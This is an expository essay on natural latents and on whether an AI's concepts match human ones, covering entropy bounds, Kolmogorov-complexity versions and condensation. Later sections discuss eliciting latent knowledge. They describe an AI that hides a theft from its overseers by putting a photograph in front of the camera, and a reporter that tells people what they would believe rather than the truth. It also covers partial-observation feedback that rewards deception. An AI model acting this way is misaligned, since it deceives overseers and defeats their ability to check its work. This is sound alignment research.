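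The test cases also have to vary. If every container is at 20 °C, the two readings are almost independent, so even an empty latent passes. The researcher should first confirm that X1 helps to predict X2 when M is left out.

Once the AI has seen both regions, its activations may contain a copy of each reading, in which case X1 adds nothing. A more informative test is to show the AI only the first region and check whether its activations then contain everything in X1 that helps to predict X2. A raw copy of X1 would still pass, so the researcher also needs to check how much else M contains.

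To translate a particular human concept, people can choose the observables themselves. They need two sources of evidence that each determine the concept's value almost completely, and they can check this redundancy from their own records without looking inside the AI.

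## When the two disagree about probabilities

People can check from their own records that two sources of evidence nearly always agree about a concept. The AI may expect them to disagree more often, because it has learned from different data or has just seen something the people have not. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, Wentworth said that the theorems are not always robust when two agents agree only approximately about the observables, although a version based on compression, the subject of *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, does not have this weakness.

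### Two distributions in one bound

The uniqueness theorem adds three errors, and its proof measures all of them under the same probabilities. Let P be the human's distribution over X1 and X2, and let Q be the AI's. If P and Q differ, we know only that the AI's latent M leaves little of the dependence between X1 and X2 unexplained under Q, and that each observable nearly determines the human's latent T under P. The proof can't add these errors, because an entropy that is small under P may be large under Q. For example, the human expects the two thermometers always to match, while the AI believes they are independent. The first reading is then an exact natural latent under P, but under Q the second reading leaves a full bit of uncertainty about it.

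Wentworth and Lorell prove a lemma in their appendix that partly bridges the gap. If Q satisfies a factorisation exactly, and the KL divergence D(P‖Q) is at most δ, then P satisfies the same factorisation to within δ. Suppose that M mediates exactly under Q. Keep the AI's rule for computing M from the data, but let the data follow P. M then mediates to within D(P‖Q), and the theorem gives

H_P(T|M) ≤ D(P‖Q) + H_P(T|X1) + H_P(T|X2)

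where the subscript shows whose probabilities apply. So a small disagreement does little harm by the human's reckoning if the AI's latent explains the correlation perfectly. If M mediates only approximately, the lemma no longer applies. The human may give much more weight than the AI does to the cases where M explains the data badly, and then a negligible error under Q becomes a serious one under P. The bound is also infinite if the AI gives probability zero to anything the human considers possible.

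### Evidence that only the AI has

If a human and an AI start with the same probabilities and the AI then reads a private sensor, an exact translation stays exact. An error of ε bits, however, can grow to as much as ε/p bits if the reading had probability p.

Let E be the sensor's reading. Learning E can't increase the uncertainty about T on average, so

Σ P(e) · H(T|M, E = e) ≤ H(T|M)

No term in the sum is negative, so each term is at most the right-hand side, which is at most ε. Dividing a term by the probability p of its reading gives the bound ε/p. A reading with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of evidence, so each additional bit doubles the bound.

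In the example of Carol's coin, the theorem limits the uncertainty about the first batch's majority, given the bias, to 0.058 bits. Suppose the AI privately learns that the bias lies between 0.48 and 0.52. Carol considered every bias equally likely, so she gave this a probability of 0.04, which makes it about 4.6 bits of evidence. The bound rises to 0.058/0.04, or 1.45 bits. This new bound is useless because Wentworth and Lorell's script treats the majority as having two possible values, so its uncertainty can't exceed 1 bit anyway.

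The actual error is nearly as bad. In 1,000 flips of a roughly fair coin, the frequency of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so the majority is often uncertain when the bias is within 0.02 of one half. A normal approximation, averaged over the range, gives 0.80 bits of uncertainty for someone who knows the exact bias and 0.93 bits for someone who knows only the range and the second batch. A person who guesses the majority from the bias is now wrong 28% of the time, compared with 1.3% before the news.

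The bias had a 0.96 probability of lying outside the range, and if the AI had learned that it did, the uncertainty would have fallen from 0.041 bits to about 0.010. More generally, the readings that leave more than c bits of uncertainty have a combined probability of at most ε/c. For Carol's majority, the readings that leave more than half a bit have a combined probability of at most 12%. This is reassuring if people consult the AI about typical cases, but they may well consult it mainly about close calls, where the translation is worst.

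For a detailed sensor, only the average guarantee is useful. If a sensor returns 40 unpredictable bits, each possible reading has a probability of about one in a trillion, so the bound for a single reading is about a trillion times ε. An ordinary reading may be harmless, but it gets the same bound as a harmful one.

Private evidence can also stop the AI's latent from mediating. For example, two flips of a fair coin are independent, so an empty latent mediates between them. Once the AI learns that the flips matched, each flip determines the other, and the empty latent no longer mediates. The limit of ε/p still holds for any T that the theorem covered beforehand, because it applies directly to the uncertainty about T given M. But the AI may now need a new latent, and the earlier agreement gives the human no guarantee about concepts that the new evidence makes relevant.

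### Different models of the same data

Disagreement can also persist without private evidence, because two agents may have learned different models. One-way translation, from the AI's latent to the human's, does not need the two distributions to be equal. Apply the theorem entirely under the AI's probabilities:

H_Q(T|M) ≤ I_Q(X1;X2|M) + H_Q(T|X1) + H_Q(T|X2)

The human's distribution P does not appear. The human contributes only the definition of T, which we can take to be a function f1 of X1, so that H_Q(T|X1) is zero. The only other requirement is that X2 nearly determines T under the AI's distribution Q. Suppose the human thinks a sealed container of gas is probably at about 20 °C and the AI thinks it is at about 80 °C. Their distributions hardly overlap, but both expect the left and right regions to have the same temperature, so a mediating latent in the AI's model still determines the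 temperature.

T can be an exact function of M only if the AI gives probability zero to every case in which the two observables imply different values of T. A contributor to the discussion of *Natural Latents: The Math* called probabilities of zero "extremely load-bearing" for exact natural latents. An AI that considers a sensor fault possible, however unlikely, will seldom give a mismatch a probability of exactly zero.

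A small disagreement has a limited effect on a small concept. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two agents give to any event involving X1 and X2, a quantity known as the total variation distance. If the human is certain that f1(X1) = f2(X2), the AI gives a mismatch a probability of at most d. Fano's inequality converts this into entropy. If T has 2ᵏ possible values, then

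H_Q(T|X2) ≤ h(d) + d · log₂(2ᵏ − 1)

which is roughly h(d) + d·k. The first term is the uncertainty about whether there is a mismatch, and the second allows up to k bits for the true value of T when there is one. For a 10-bit latent and a disagreement of 0.01, this comes to 0.18 bits.

The human's own redundancy may already be approximate. Alhejji and Smith proved in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation* (2019) that the same expression limits how much a conditional entropy can change between two distributions at distance d. The limit doesn't depend on how many values X2 can take, which matters when X2 describes every atom in a region of gas. It also can't be improved in general, because some pairs of distributions reach it.

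In the earlier example of two digital thermometers, T was the number of whole degrees on the first display, and the second display left 0.063 bits of uncertainty about it. If T has ten possible values and the AI's probabilities for the two displays differ from the human's by at most 0.01, the second display leaves the AI with at most 0.063 + 0.113 = 0.176 bits of uncertainty about T. Someone who computes T from a perfectly mediating latent would then be wrong at most 9% of the time.

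The bound grows with the size of the concept:

| Size of the human's latent (bits) | Added error if d = 0.01 (bits) | Added error if d = 0.001 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.08 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 1.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

This partly supports the hope that an AI must share human concepts wherever it doesn't predict much better than people do, but the guarantee can be weak even when their forecasts score almost equally well. For the earlier gap of 0.01 bits in average score, d is at most about 0.06, and the added error is at most 0.32 bits for a yes-or-no concept and 0.9 bits for a 10-bit one.

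### Large concepts

Errors as large as those in the table's last row can occur. Suppose two archives each hold a text of a million unpredictable bits. The human is certain the texts are identical, while the AI gives a 1% chance that they are unrelated. T is the text in the first archive. The AI can use a latent M that records whether the texts are identical and, if they are, what they say. M mediates exactly, because unrelated texts have no correlation to explain. But when the texts are unrelated, M contains no information about T, so the AI's average uncertainty about T given M is 10,000 bits.

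The same translation is nearly perfect under the human's probabilities. D(P‖Q) is log₂(1/0.99), or 0.015 bits, and both redundancy errors are zero, so the bound in the first equation above is also 0.015 bits. The human would expect to recover the text from the AI's latent, but whether that expectation is justified depends on whose probabilities are right.

If we measure error by how often a translation is wrong, rather than in bits, the limit doesn't grow with the size of the concept. Wentworth has said that the published proofs rely heavily on the way KL errors add up, so another measure of error needs a different argument. If M mediates exactly, f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent once M is known. The chance that two independent variables agree can't exceed the probability of the first one's most likely value. Someone who knows M and guesses that value is therefore wrong no more often than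 the two observables imply different values of T. If the human assigns probability r to such a mismatch, the AI assigns it at most r + d, which limits the rate of wrong translations. When M leaves I bits unexplained, the limit rises by at most 0.59√I.

In the archive example, this guarantees the right text at least 99% of the time under the AI's probabilities. The 10,000 bits come entirely from the other 1%. Being right 99% of the time may be good enough for a search engine, but not for a system that has to detect forged copies.

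Translation from the human's latent to the AI's is more fragile. It requires T to mediate under Q, and the relevant error is

I_Q(X1;X2|T) = H_Q(X1|T) − H_Q(X1|X2,T)

Each entropy on the right can differ from its value under P by about h(d) + d·n, where n is the number of bits in X1. The size of the observables now matters as well as the size of the concept.

In a variant of the archive example, the human believes the two texts share only a subject, while the AI gives a 1% chance that one archive copied the other's text. The subject is clear from either text. The AI's latent records the subject and, if there was copying, the text itself. Either archive determines this latent to within 0.08 bits, so it is approximately natural for the AI, just as the subject is natural for the human. The AI's latent determines the subject, but the subject leaves about 10,000 bits of uncertainty about the AI's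 latent. Under a single distribution, two natural latents with such small errors would be almost equivalent.

Approximate agreement can also disappear when both agents receive the same evidence. Their opinions can then differ by more than their priors did, contrary to one reader's guess. Suppose a human and an AI both give a fire that sets off the alarm a probability of 0.1%. The human gives a false alarm 0.1% and the AI gives it 0.9%, so their probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.8 percentage points. When the alarm sounds, the human thinks a fire is 50% likely and the AI thinks it is 10% likely. In general, shared evidence can increase the distance between two distributions from d to as much as d divided by the larger of the two probabilities that the agents gave to that evidence.

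### One percent of noise

Exact shared variables are much more sensitive to noise than approximate ones. Let X1 be a fair coin flip and let X2 copy it, except that 1% of the time an independent fair flip replaces the copy. Half of these replacements match X1 by chance, so X2 differs from X1 0.5% of the time. Without the noise, X1 and X2 have exactly one bit in common by every measure. With it, the Gács–Körner common information, which counts only information that X1 and X2 each determine exactly, drops to 0. The mutual information drops only to 0.955 bits, and Wyner's common information to 0.995 bits.

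*An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) states that Wyner's measure is a uniformly continuous function of the joint distribution, while the Gács–Körner measure is discontinuous. Karakasis and Saad add that the Gács–Körner measure is zero for most distributions of practical interest. A human and an AI who disagree only about whether a fault is impossible or rare can therefore disagree about whether any exact shared variable exists.

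This barely affects approximate translation. If the human believes that the copy is perfect and the AI knows about the noise, their distributions are 0.005 apart. For a one-bit concept, the added error is at most h(0.005), or 0.045 bits, which equals the AI's uncertainty about X1 given X2. Karakasis and Saad describe Salamatian and colleagues' relaxed version of the Gács–Körner measure, which allows H(f(X1)|X2) to be up to a chosen δ. This conditional entropy is the redundancy error of a latent computed from X1, and setting δ to 0.05 bits is enough to recover the shared bit.

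Another relaxation allows the shared variable W to be random, but requires its probabilities given X1 to match those given X2 whenever the two values can occur together. This doesn't help with the noisy bit. All four combinations of X1 and X2 are possible, so W would need to have the same probabilities whatever their values, and would carry no information about either. Karakasis and Saad explain that researchers who train neural networks on this definition penalise differences between the two sets of probabilities instead of forbidding them, which leaves room for noise.

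A small chance of disagreement on each bit can make agreement on many bits unlikely. In *On extracting common random bits from correlated sources*, Bogdanov and Mossel (2010) studied two parties who each hold a long string of fair bits. At each position, the two strings differ with probability ε, independently of the other positions. Without communicating, each party must output k bits, with all outputs equally likely. Bogdanov and Mossel proved that, whatever method the parties use, their outputs match with probability at most 2^(−kε/(1−ε)).

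For ε = 0.005, the limit is 97% for 10 bits, 50% for 200 and 3% for 1,000. If the parties output their first k bits, they agree 95%, 37% and 0.7% of the time. For long outputs, Bogdanov and Mossel give a better method, in which the parties fix a list of strings in advance and each reports the listed string nearest to its own. Their work was motivated by attempts to give cheap chips unique identifiers based on tiny variations in manufacture. A chip may produce a slightly different identifier each time someone reads it.

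A human who believes the copies are perfect and an AI that allows for the noise differ by only 0.005 in the probability they give to one bit being copied correctly. For a string of 1,000 bits, they differ by 0.993, because the AI gives a perfect copy of the whole string a probability of only 0.7%. Close agreement about each small part of the data therefore doesn't guarantee close agreement about the whole. But the second string leaves only about 45 bits of uncertainty about the 1,000 bits in the first, so a translation can be mostly right even if it is almost never perfect.

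Coarser concepts help only if the data contain something to average. With independent fair bits, the best one-bit output is the first bit, on which the parties agree 99.5% of the time. For long strings, they would agree on the majority of all the bits only about 95.5% of the time, because the majority in many fair flips is often narrow. In a gas, by contrast, every molecule gives some evidence about the same temperature, so small errors in the individual measurements can average out.

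### Latents that work under every mixture

The two agents could look for a latent that is natural under both of their distributions, instead of requiring the distributions to be equal. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) presents a theorem about such latents. The theorem was motivated by a puzzle about what makes redness the same concept in different objects, since it seems to be a natural latent over the parts of a red marker and also over the parts of a red car.

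A mixture of several distributions over the same observables gives each one a weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose a single rule gives the latent's value, or the probabilities of its values, from the data, whatever the weights are. If the latent is natural to within ε for every choice of weights, it is natural to within ε under each of the original distributions, because one choice puts all the weight on that distribution.

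A commenter gave the example of a trading firm that predicts the closing prices of the S&P 500 with a weighted average of several models. A latent called "market factors" explains why the prices move together, and the firm can estimate it from either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered shares in an alphabetical list. If this works for every set of weights, each model must take market factors into account. It fails if one model picks prices at random. That model would have little effect at a weight of 1%, but at 100% the odd-numbered shares would give no information about the even-numbered ones. A reply confirmed this reading.

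Another commenter described how varying the weights could isolate a concept. If 99% of the images in a collection show red cars and 1% show red apples, the best latent is mostly about cars. That latent fails when the apples are given more weight, and only the redness that cars and apples share works for every mixture.

The post also offers a stronger version, which needs only one set of weights. It requires the errors to be at most ε at those weights and not to change, to first order, when the weights change slightly. The conclusion is that the error under a distribution with weight α is at most ε/α. This is correct for redundancy, even without the condition about changing weights. Someone who doesn't know which distribution applies can't predict the latent from X1 better, on average, than someone who does, so the error under the mixture is at least the weighted average of the separate errors.

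But the stronger version is false for mediation. Suppose the human is certain that two switches are always in the same position, and the AI is certain that they are always in opposite positions. In an equal mixture the switches are independent, so an empty latent mediates perfectly. Its error at weight α is 1 − h(α), which is smallest at α = 1/2, so small changes from equal weights have no first-order effect on the error. Yet under each agent's own distribution, the empty latent leaves one bit unexplained. After expanding the logarithm of the mixture, the published proof mistakenly treats an average under one distribution as an average under another.

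Testing a few nearby weights wouldn't reveal this problem, because the error in the example never exceeds 0.0072 bits for weights between 45% and 55%. When the observables and the latent have finitely many values, the error is an analytic function of the weights, so if it is exactly constant over some range, it is constant everywhere and the conclusion holds. No finite set of measurements could establish that the error is exactly constant over a range, so it is simpler to test the latent under each distribution separately.

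The theorem therefore allows a human and an AI to assign different probabilities to X1 and X2, but they must share the same observables, the same partition and one fixed rule for the latent, and this latent must be natural under both distributions. Any mediator the AI uses then determines this latent under the AI's probabilities, to within the usual errors. If the AI's own latent is natural too, each latent determines the other.

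People can run the test under P on the human's records. For Q, they could ask the AI to generate pairs of observables according to its own predictions, apply f1 to the first of each pair and f2 to the second, and count the mismatches. If the AI gives mismatches a probability of 1%, about 300 pairs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This tests the redundancy of the human's concept without anyone finding that concept inside the AI. The result holds only if the generated pairs reflect the probabilities the AI actually uses, and only until new evidence changes them.

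## Whether description length can replace shared probabilities

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* treats the data as fixed strings of 0s and 1s and measures information by the length of computer programs. It uses no probabilities, so it avoids comparing two sets of them.

### Natural latents for strings

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on a chosen computer. A string of a million zeros has a very short program. A record of a million fair coin flips almost always needs a program about a million bits long, because there are far fewer short programs than possible sequences of flips. K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x. These quantities follow nearly the same rules as entropies, with errors that grow only as the logarithm of the complexity. Unlike entropy, which is an average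 over all possible outcomes, K describes one particular string.

Suppose the data consist of strings x1 to xn. A machine rebuilds each string xi from a latent string and a private string that supplies the remaining details.

- L satisfies mediation if L and all n private strings together are within ε bits of the shortest such description of the whole data set.
- L' satisfies redundancy if, for each xi separately, L' and one private string are within ε' bits of the shortest such description of xi.

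Mediation requires L to include anything that two strings have in common, since writing it twice would waste space. Redundancy allows L' to include only what every string contains.

For example, suppose four records of vodka shots are each 10,000 bits long. Each starts with the same random-looking 2,000-bit recipe, followed by 8,000 random bits about the glass and the lighting. Writing the recipe once and the details four times takes 34,000 bits instead of 40,000, and the recipe satisfies both conditions. If L also contained the details of the first shot, the total would still be 34,000 bits, but redundancy would fail because the other three records don't contain those details. If L contained only half the recipe, the other half would be written four times, and mediation would fail by 3,000 bits.

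The theorem is

K(L'|L) ≤ O(ε + ε' + log K(x))

where x is the whole data set and O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". If two latent strings both satisfy both conditions, a short program computes each from the other.

The proof first turns the two conditions into statements about complexity. If a description of all the data has almost no waste, the strings share almost nothing once L is known. And if L' is part of a nearly shortest program for xi, then xi almost determines L', because a string has few shortest programs and it takes little information to say which one is meant. The rest follows the earlier proof. For two strings, and leaving out logarithmic terms, the bound is

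K(L'|L) ≤ I(x1:x2|L) + K(L'|x1) + K(L'|x2)

where I(x1:x2|L) is the number of bits saved by describing x1 and x2 together instead of separately, once L is known. This form is slightly more generous than the published conditions. An AI's latent that also contained an unrelated sensor log would waste space as a description of x, but the log would not affect any term on the right.

A reviewer of the post welcomed the transfer to algorithmic information theory, the study of Kolmogorov complexity. The reviewer thought it suggested that natural latents are useful for foundational questions about agents and don't just reflect a habit of treating Bayesian networks as the right way to model the world. The reviewer also wanted an example and proposed making one by running a single program on many random inputs. This works when every output reveals the program, as every vodka record reveals the recipe,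 but fails if the program contains a long random string that it never uses.

### The customer and the bartender

The post's title refers to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. The reference article *Solomonoff induction* explains that the method considers every computable way of predicting the data, gives more weight to simpler ones and adjusts the weights as data arrive. The method needs infinite computing power.

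Suppose two such predictors are a customer and a bartender in a foreign bar. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points at a drawing on the menu to check, the customer agrees, and the drink that arrives is what the customer expected. If the bartender had sorted drinks by alcohol content and the customer by colour, a customer who wanted something blue might have got something pink. The two agreed on a category by pointing at a couple of examples, without needing a long list of labelled ones.

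In the post's explanation, the customer and the bartender have observed the same eight drinks. One string is a natural latent over drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7, a second over drinks 3 and 4, and a third over drinks 6 and 8. Drinks in different groups share no information. At most one such grouping exists, because two drinks belong to the same group exactly when they share information. Within each group, the theorem makes the customer's latent and the bartender's nearly equivalent. Pointing at drink 7 therefore picks out a group and its latent. The bartender combines that latent with fresh random details to make a new drink, which also fits the customer's latent.

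Real drinks, however, are all liquids in containers, so strictly speaking all eight share information and belong in one group. The post deals with this by giving both parties the same background knowledge, which they can leave out of their descriptions. It calls this shared knowledge the main reason to expect such simple groups in a complicated world. Each party should use only knowledge that they expect the other to have. The post doesn't work out how approximation affects the grouping, for example whether two otherwise unrelated drinks in the same brand of glass share enough information to merge their groups, since they share only a little.

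### What no longer has to match

The customer and the bartender can assign different probabilities, as long as each has a nearly shortest description of the data they share. A forecaster who gave the data probability p can describe it in about −log₂ p bits, so forecasters who disagree can still have descriptions of almost the same length.

Suppose a coin lands heads 7,000 times in 10,000 flips. One forecaster was certain that the chance of heads was 70%, and the other was certain that it was 71%. The second forecaster's description of the flips is only 3.5 bits longer than the first's. Yet their probabilities for some events involving the whole sequence differ by as much as 0.73, which makes the earlier bounds based on that difference useless. In the string version, the 3.5 bits are added to the other errors, which is possible because all the errors concern the same data and are lengths in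 the same unit.

The string version also guarantees less. In the earlier two-archive example, if the human and the AI can both read the archives and the texts match, the text is a natural latent for both of them. The AI's 10,000 bits of uncertainty came entirely from the possibility that the texts were unrelated, and the string theorem does not cover possibilities that didn't happen.

The logarithmic terms are a more practical limitation, because they can be larger than many useful latents. Carol's 1,000 flips give about 4.4 bits of information about her coin's bias, but the logarithm of 1,000 is about 10. A complete molecular record of the cubic centimetre of argon is 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits long, and the logarithm of that length is about 69. Stating the temperature to a millionth of a degree within a ten-degree range takes 23 bits. So the string theorem doesn't guarantee that an AI's latent determines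 the temperature of one container, even though the original theorem did.

Longer records fix this. Suppose the two digital thermometers have recorded the temperatures of 10,000 containers, and each of ten whole-degree values is equally common. The list of whole degrees from the first thermometer contains about 33,000 bits, and the second thermometer's record leaves about 630 of them undetermined. That is 0.063 bits per container, as in the probabilistic version, and a logarithmic term of around 16 bits is small by comparison. The frequencies in the record replace the shared probabilities, and they are the same for everyone who has the record.

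### What still has to match

In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper, Wentworth suggested that the string version gets around the problem of approximate agreement "to some extent". A commenter asked how, since both parties still observe the same data points, even if they can also use extra information that adds bits to the description. The post calls this shared observation its "most egregious simplification".

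Agreement on Observables has two requirements, and Wentworth and the commenter are discussing different ones. The string version relaxes the requirement of equal probabilities but still requires the same observables, divided in the same way. It therefore helps when a human and an AI have learned different models from the same records, but it doesn't apply directly when the AI has a list of molecular positions and the human has a thermometer reading.

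The theorem also assumes a shared computer, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Two parties with different machines can account for the difference by increasing the errors by the number of bits one machine needs to simulate the other. Translation needs this increase to be small compared with the latent. Abram Demski, in a review of a related theory called *Condensation* (2025), explains that the increase is usually considered harmless because it is constant, and so becomes insignificant as the data grow. But more data don't always make the latent bigger. The vodka recipe stays 2,000 bits long however many shots the bar serves. If the simulator takes 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes, the theorem guarantees nothing about the recipe.

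Choosing a machine also means choosing prior probabilities. A Solomonoff predictor gives a program of length k a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so two predictors with the same machine start with the same prior. If each machine can simulate the other in c bits, their priors for any string differ by a factor of at most about 2ᶜ. The string version therefore allows the probabilities to differ by a large but limited factor instead of requiring them to be equal, and adds c bits to the error. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) argues that compressibility is better seen as a specific assumption about how to learn from data than as an objective measure of simplicity.

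For a person and an AI, the difference in background knowledge may be the larger problem. Someone who reads the two coded notes without knowing how the coins landed needs only two more bits to see what the notes share, but a person who lacks most of what an AI learned in training may need far more.

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can calculate it for every string. Someone who fails to find a shorter description of a string has little evidence that none exists. The customer and the bartender therefore have no general way to check that they meet the theorem's conditions.

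Even a short translation program may be impossible to find or take too long to run. Suppose x1 is a book and x2 is the same book encrypted with a 256-bit key. A program that contains the key can recover the book from x2, so the book is a natural latent over the pair to within a few hundred bits. But someone with only the encrypted copy can't read the book. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to rethink information for learners with limited computing power. The reviewer who welcomed the string version also wondered whether it would carry over to some efficiently computable alternatives to Kolmogorov complexity that the reviewer had devised but not yet published.

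### Condensation

Demski's review describes a theory by Sam Eisenstat, who also looks for conditions under which two agents will find the same latents. Demski uses the example of an information desk, where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, so information that several answers need should go in one shared notebook. Ordinary compression instead minimises the total length of the notebooks and may scramble their contents together.

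In *Elementary Condensation*, Kirchner (2026) gives an example in which a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then "cat" or "dog" for animals, or "hammer" or "saw" for tools. Storing each word separately takes two bits per word, so a question about the first two words takes four bits, one more than necessary, because the topic is stored twice. If the topic has its own notebook, tagged with all three words, every question takes the minimum number of bits. If that notebook is tagged with only the second and third words, the question about the first two takes four bits again.

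Eisenstat proved that two systems of latents must correspond if both reach the minimum for every question. For any set of questions, the latents relevant to all of them in one system together determine those in the other, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that the uniqueness of exact natural latents is a special case, in which one latent contributes to every observable and the rest contribute to one each. Condensation can also handle concepts that only some of the observables share. Eisenstat has a more complicated bound for systems that are only close to the minimum. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), he expects some data, such as the path of a random walk, to allow only a loose match, with each latent in one system determined by a few in the other.

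This correspondence also requires both agents to start from the same variables. Eisenstat calls these variables "givens", and the theorem compares two latent models of the same fixed set of givens, under the same joint distribution. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski notes that condensation and natural latents both assume that a few variables correspond and then try to show that more abstract concepts do too. Eisenstat avoided the word "observables" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a way of seeing them, so a given can be a concept that the agents already share rather than a raw observation. This makes the theory more flexible, but the agents need some other reason to think they share that concept.

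Kirchner's experiments show how much the results depend on the choice of givens. He extracted candidate concepts from language models and scored them, using the words at each position in a text as the givens. In the first eight words of children's stories, some concepts saved space, and the best one detected the phrase "once upon a time there was a". In random passages from the web, none of his methods saved more than about 0.1 bits. He attributes this to his choice of givens, since related words don't consistently appear at fixed positions in random passages, and suggests that grammatical units might work better. He did not test whether two good systems of latents agree.

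Eisenstat is also working on a version that uses Kolmogorov complexity. It would remove the joint distribution but keep the given strings, as the bar example does, and it also works poorly on small pieces of data. A single coin flip takes one bit to write down even if heads has a probability of 0.99999, so a latent for the bias doesn't shorten the description. Joining many flips into one string solves this but changes the given strings. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes another remedy, which it credits to Eisenstat. The most general latent contains a probability distribution over the others, and a latent with probability p then counts as −log₂ p bits long, which can be less than one. This version uses probabilities again, but they are part of each agent's own description and add to its length, and the agents do not have to share them in advance.

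## Concepts that the shared data do not settle

With or without shared probabilities, the theorem covers only concepts that a person could work out from each shared observable or string. The reader who suggested sending an AI to gather information about future observables also pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine, even approximately.

The AI's latent may be X1 itself, so if X1 does not determine a human latent T, agreement about X1 and X2 does not guarantee that the AI represents T. The AI may still represent T because it needs T to predict something else.

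### The diamond on the screen and the diamond in the vault

Suppose a person watches a diamond in a vault through a camera, while the AI that guards the vault also has vibration and weight sensors. Let X1 and X2 be two successive minutes of video at the end of a night. On 90% of nights the diamond is still there. On 8% a thief has taken it and left an empty pedestal in view. On the other 2% a thief has taken it and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. Each minute of video shows a diamond or an empty pedestal, and everything else in it is random flicker.

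"The diamond is on the screen" is an exact natural latent over X1 and X2. Either minute alone is enough to determine whether it is true, and it explains everything the two minutes have in common.

"The diamond is in the vault" is not a redundant latent, because each minute of video leaves 0.139 bits of uncertainty about it. The diamond on the screen could be a photograph. An AI can explain the whole correlation between the two minutes with only the latent "on the screen", which doesn't determine whether the diamond is in the vault.

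Someone who trusts the screen is wrong on only 2% of nights, but those are all the nights with a photograph, so trusting the screen never exposes a hidden theft. The error grows if the AI chooses its plans by how the video will look. If it keeps only plans that end with a diamond on the screen, and half of those plans use a photograph, each minute of video leaves one bit of uncertainty about where the diamond is.

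The AI's other sensors can supply information the camera lacks. Suppose the vibration record Y1 and the weight record Y2 each register every open theft and nine in ten hidden ones, with no false alarms. Each record then leaves about 0.02 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is in the vault. By the uniqueness theorem, any latent that mediates perfectly between Y1 and Y2 leaves at most 0.041 bits.

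This holds even if the person never looks at these sensors, as long as the person's concept corresponds to readings that nearly settle it under the AI's probabilities. People can probably say what a burglar with a drill would do to a vibration sensor, but they may have no idea what to expect from an AI's plan that nobody can follow. The one-way result for finer data doesn't help here, because it covers only concepts that the human's coarser data already determine.

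### Eliciting latent knowledge

The vault simplifies one described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In the report's "SmartVault", a trained predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People rate such videos, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video they would rate highly. Some of these actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor seems to have information about these effects, because it could hardly predict the video otherwise. The problem is how to train it to report that information.

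An obvious method is to train an extra output, called a reporter, on questions that people can answer confidently, and hope that it also answers harder ones honestly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's understanding into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Both give the right answer whenever people can tell what happened, so the training data can't distinguish them. If people sometimes mislabel cases, the human simulator fits the data better.

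The training cases are those in which the shared data settle the concept. In these cases, "in the vault" and "on the screen" have the same value, so a reporter cannot learn from any number of them which one people meant.

Christiano and colleagues considered letting a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. The operator knows which trick they used, while an observer might not think of it. These labels rule out a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a more thorough observer. The more thorough observer checks for every trick a human operator could invent but still misses the ones that only an AI could invent.

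The report also assumes that each variable in a person's model is some function of the predictor's variables. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, a search through those points will find the diamond. Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what these functions should do "or even why we should expect them to exist". The theorem about natural latents gives a reason to expect them for concepts that are redundant over shared observables, but the SmartVault problem concerns concepts that are not redundant in this way.

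In 2021 the three hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards solving the problem or towards understanding why it is hard. The problem is still open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises it with causal diagrams that include an agent's decisions and incentives. It proves that sufficiently capable and well-informed agents are honest exactly when they are truthful, so correct evaluation of their answers gives them an incentive to be honest. But someone who sees only the screen can't correctly evaluate an answer about the vault. The paper also assumes that developers and agent share a language in which each question picks out one variable, and it offers no solution.

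*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under many levels of oversight and telling it which level applies. In use, the model would be asked to answer as if an ideal evaluator were overseeing it. A model that had learned to simulate people with better and better instruments could also pass this training. When asked to answer for an ideal evaluator, it might report what the best instruments would show.

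The Alignment Research Center has also looked for a way to avoid translation. Its 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests using cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the predictor expects a diamond on the screen, then checking whether the same reason applies in a new case. People and the AI would need to share only the concept "on the screen", but researchers would also need a precise definition of a reason inside a neural network, which the center did not have. One reader objected that people will often want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. A harmless new security measure might look as abnormal as a photograph placed in front of the camera.

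Finding such explanations is still the center's main aim. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, its executive director gives about a 10% chance that the center will achieve its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The director thinks good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but gives less than a 50% chance that finding an explanation for a behaviour is not much harder than training the network to show it.

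### Feedback from people who see only part of what happens

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare examples of an AI's behaviour, and training steers the AI towards the behaviour they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when people see only part of each example.

Let G(s) be the return of a sequence of events s, meaning its total value to the person. The person sees only an observation o of s and assigns a probability B(s'|o) to each sequence s' that might have produced it. They then judge o by its expected return:

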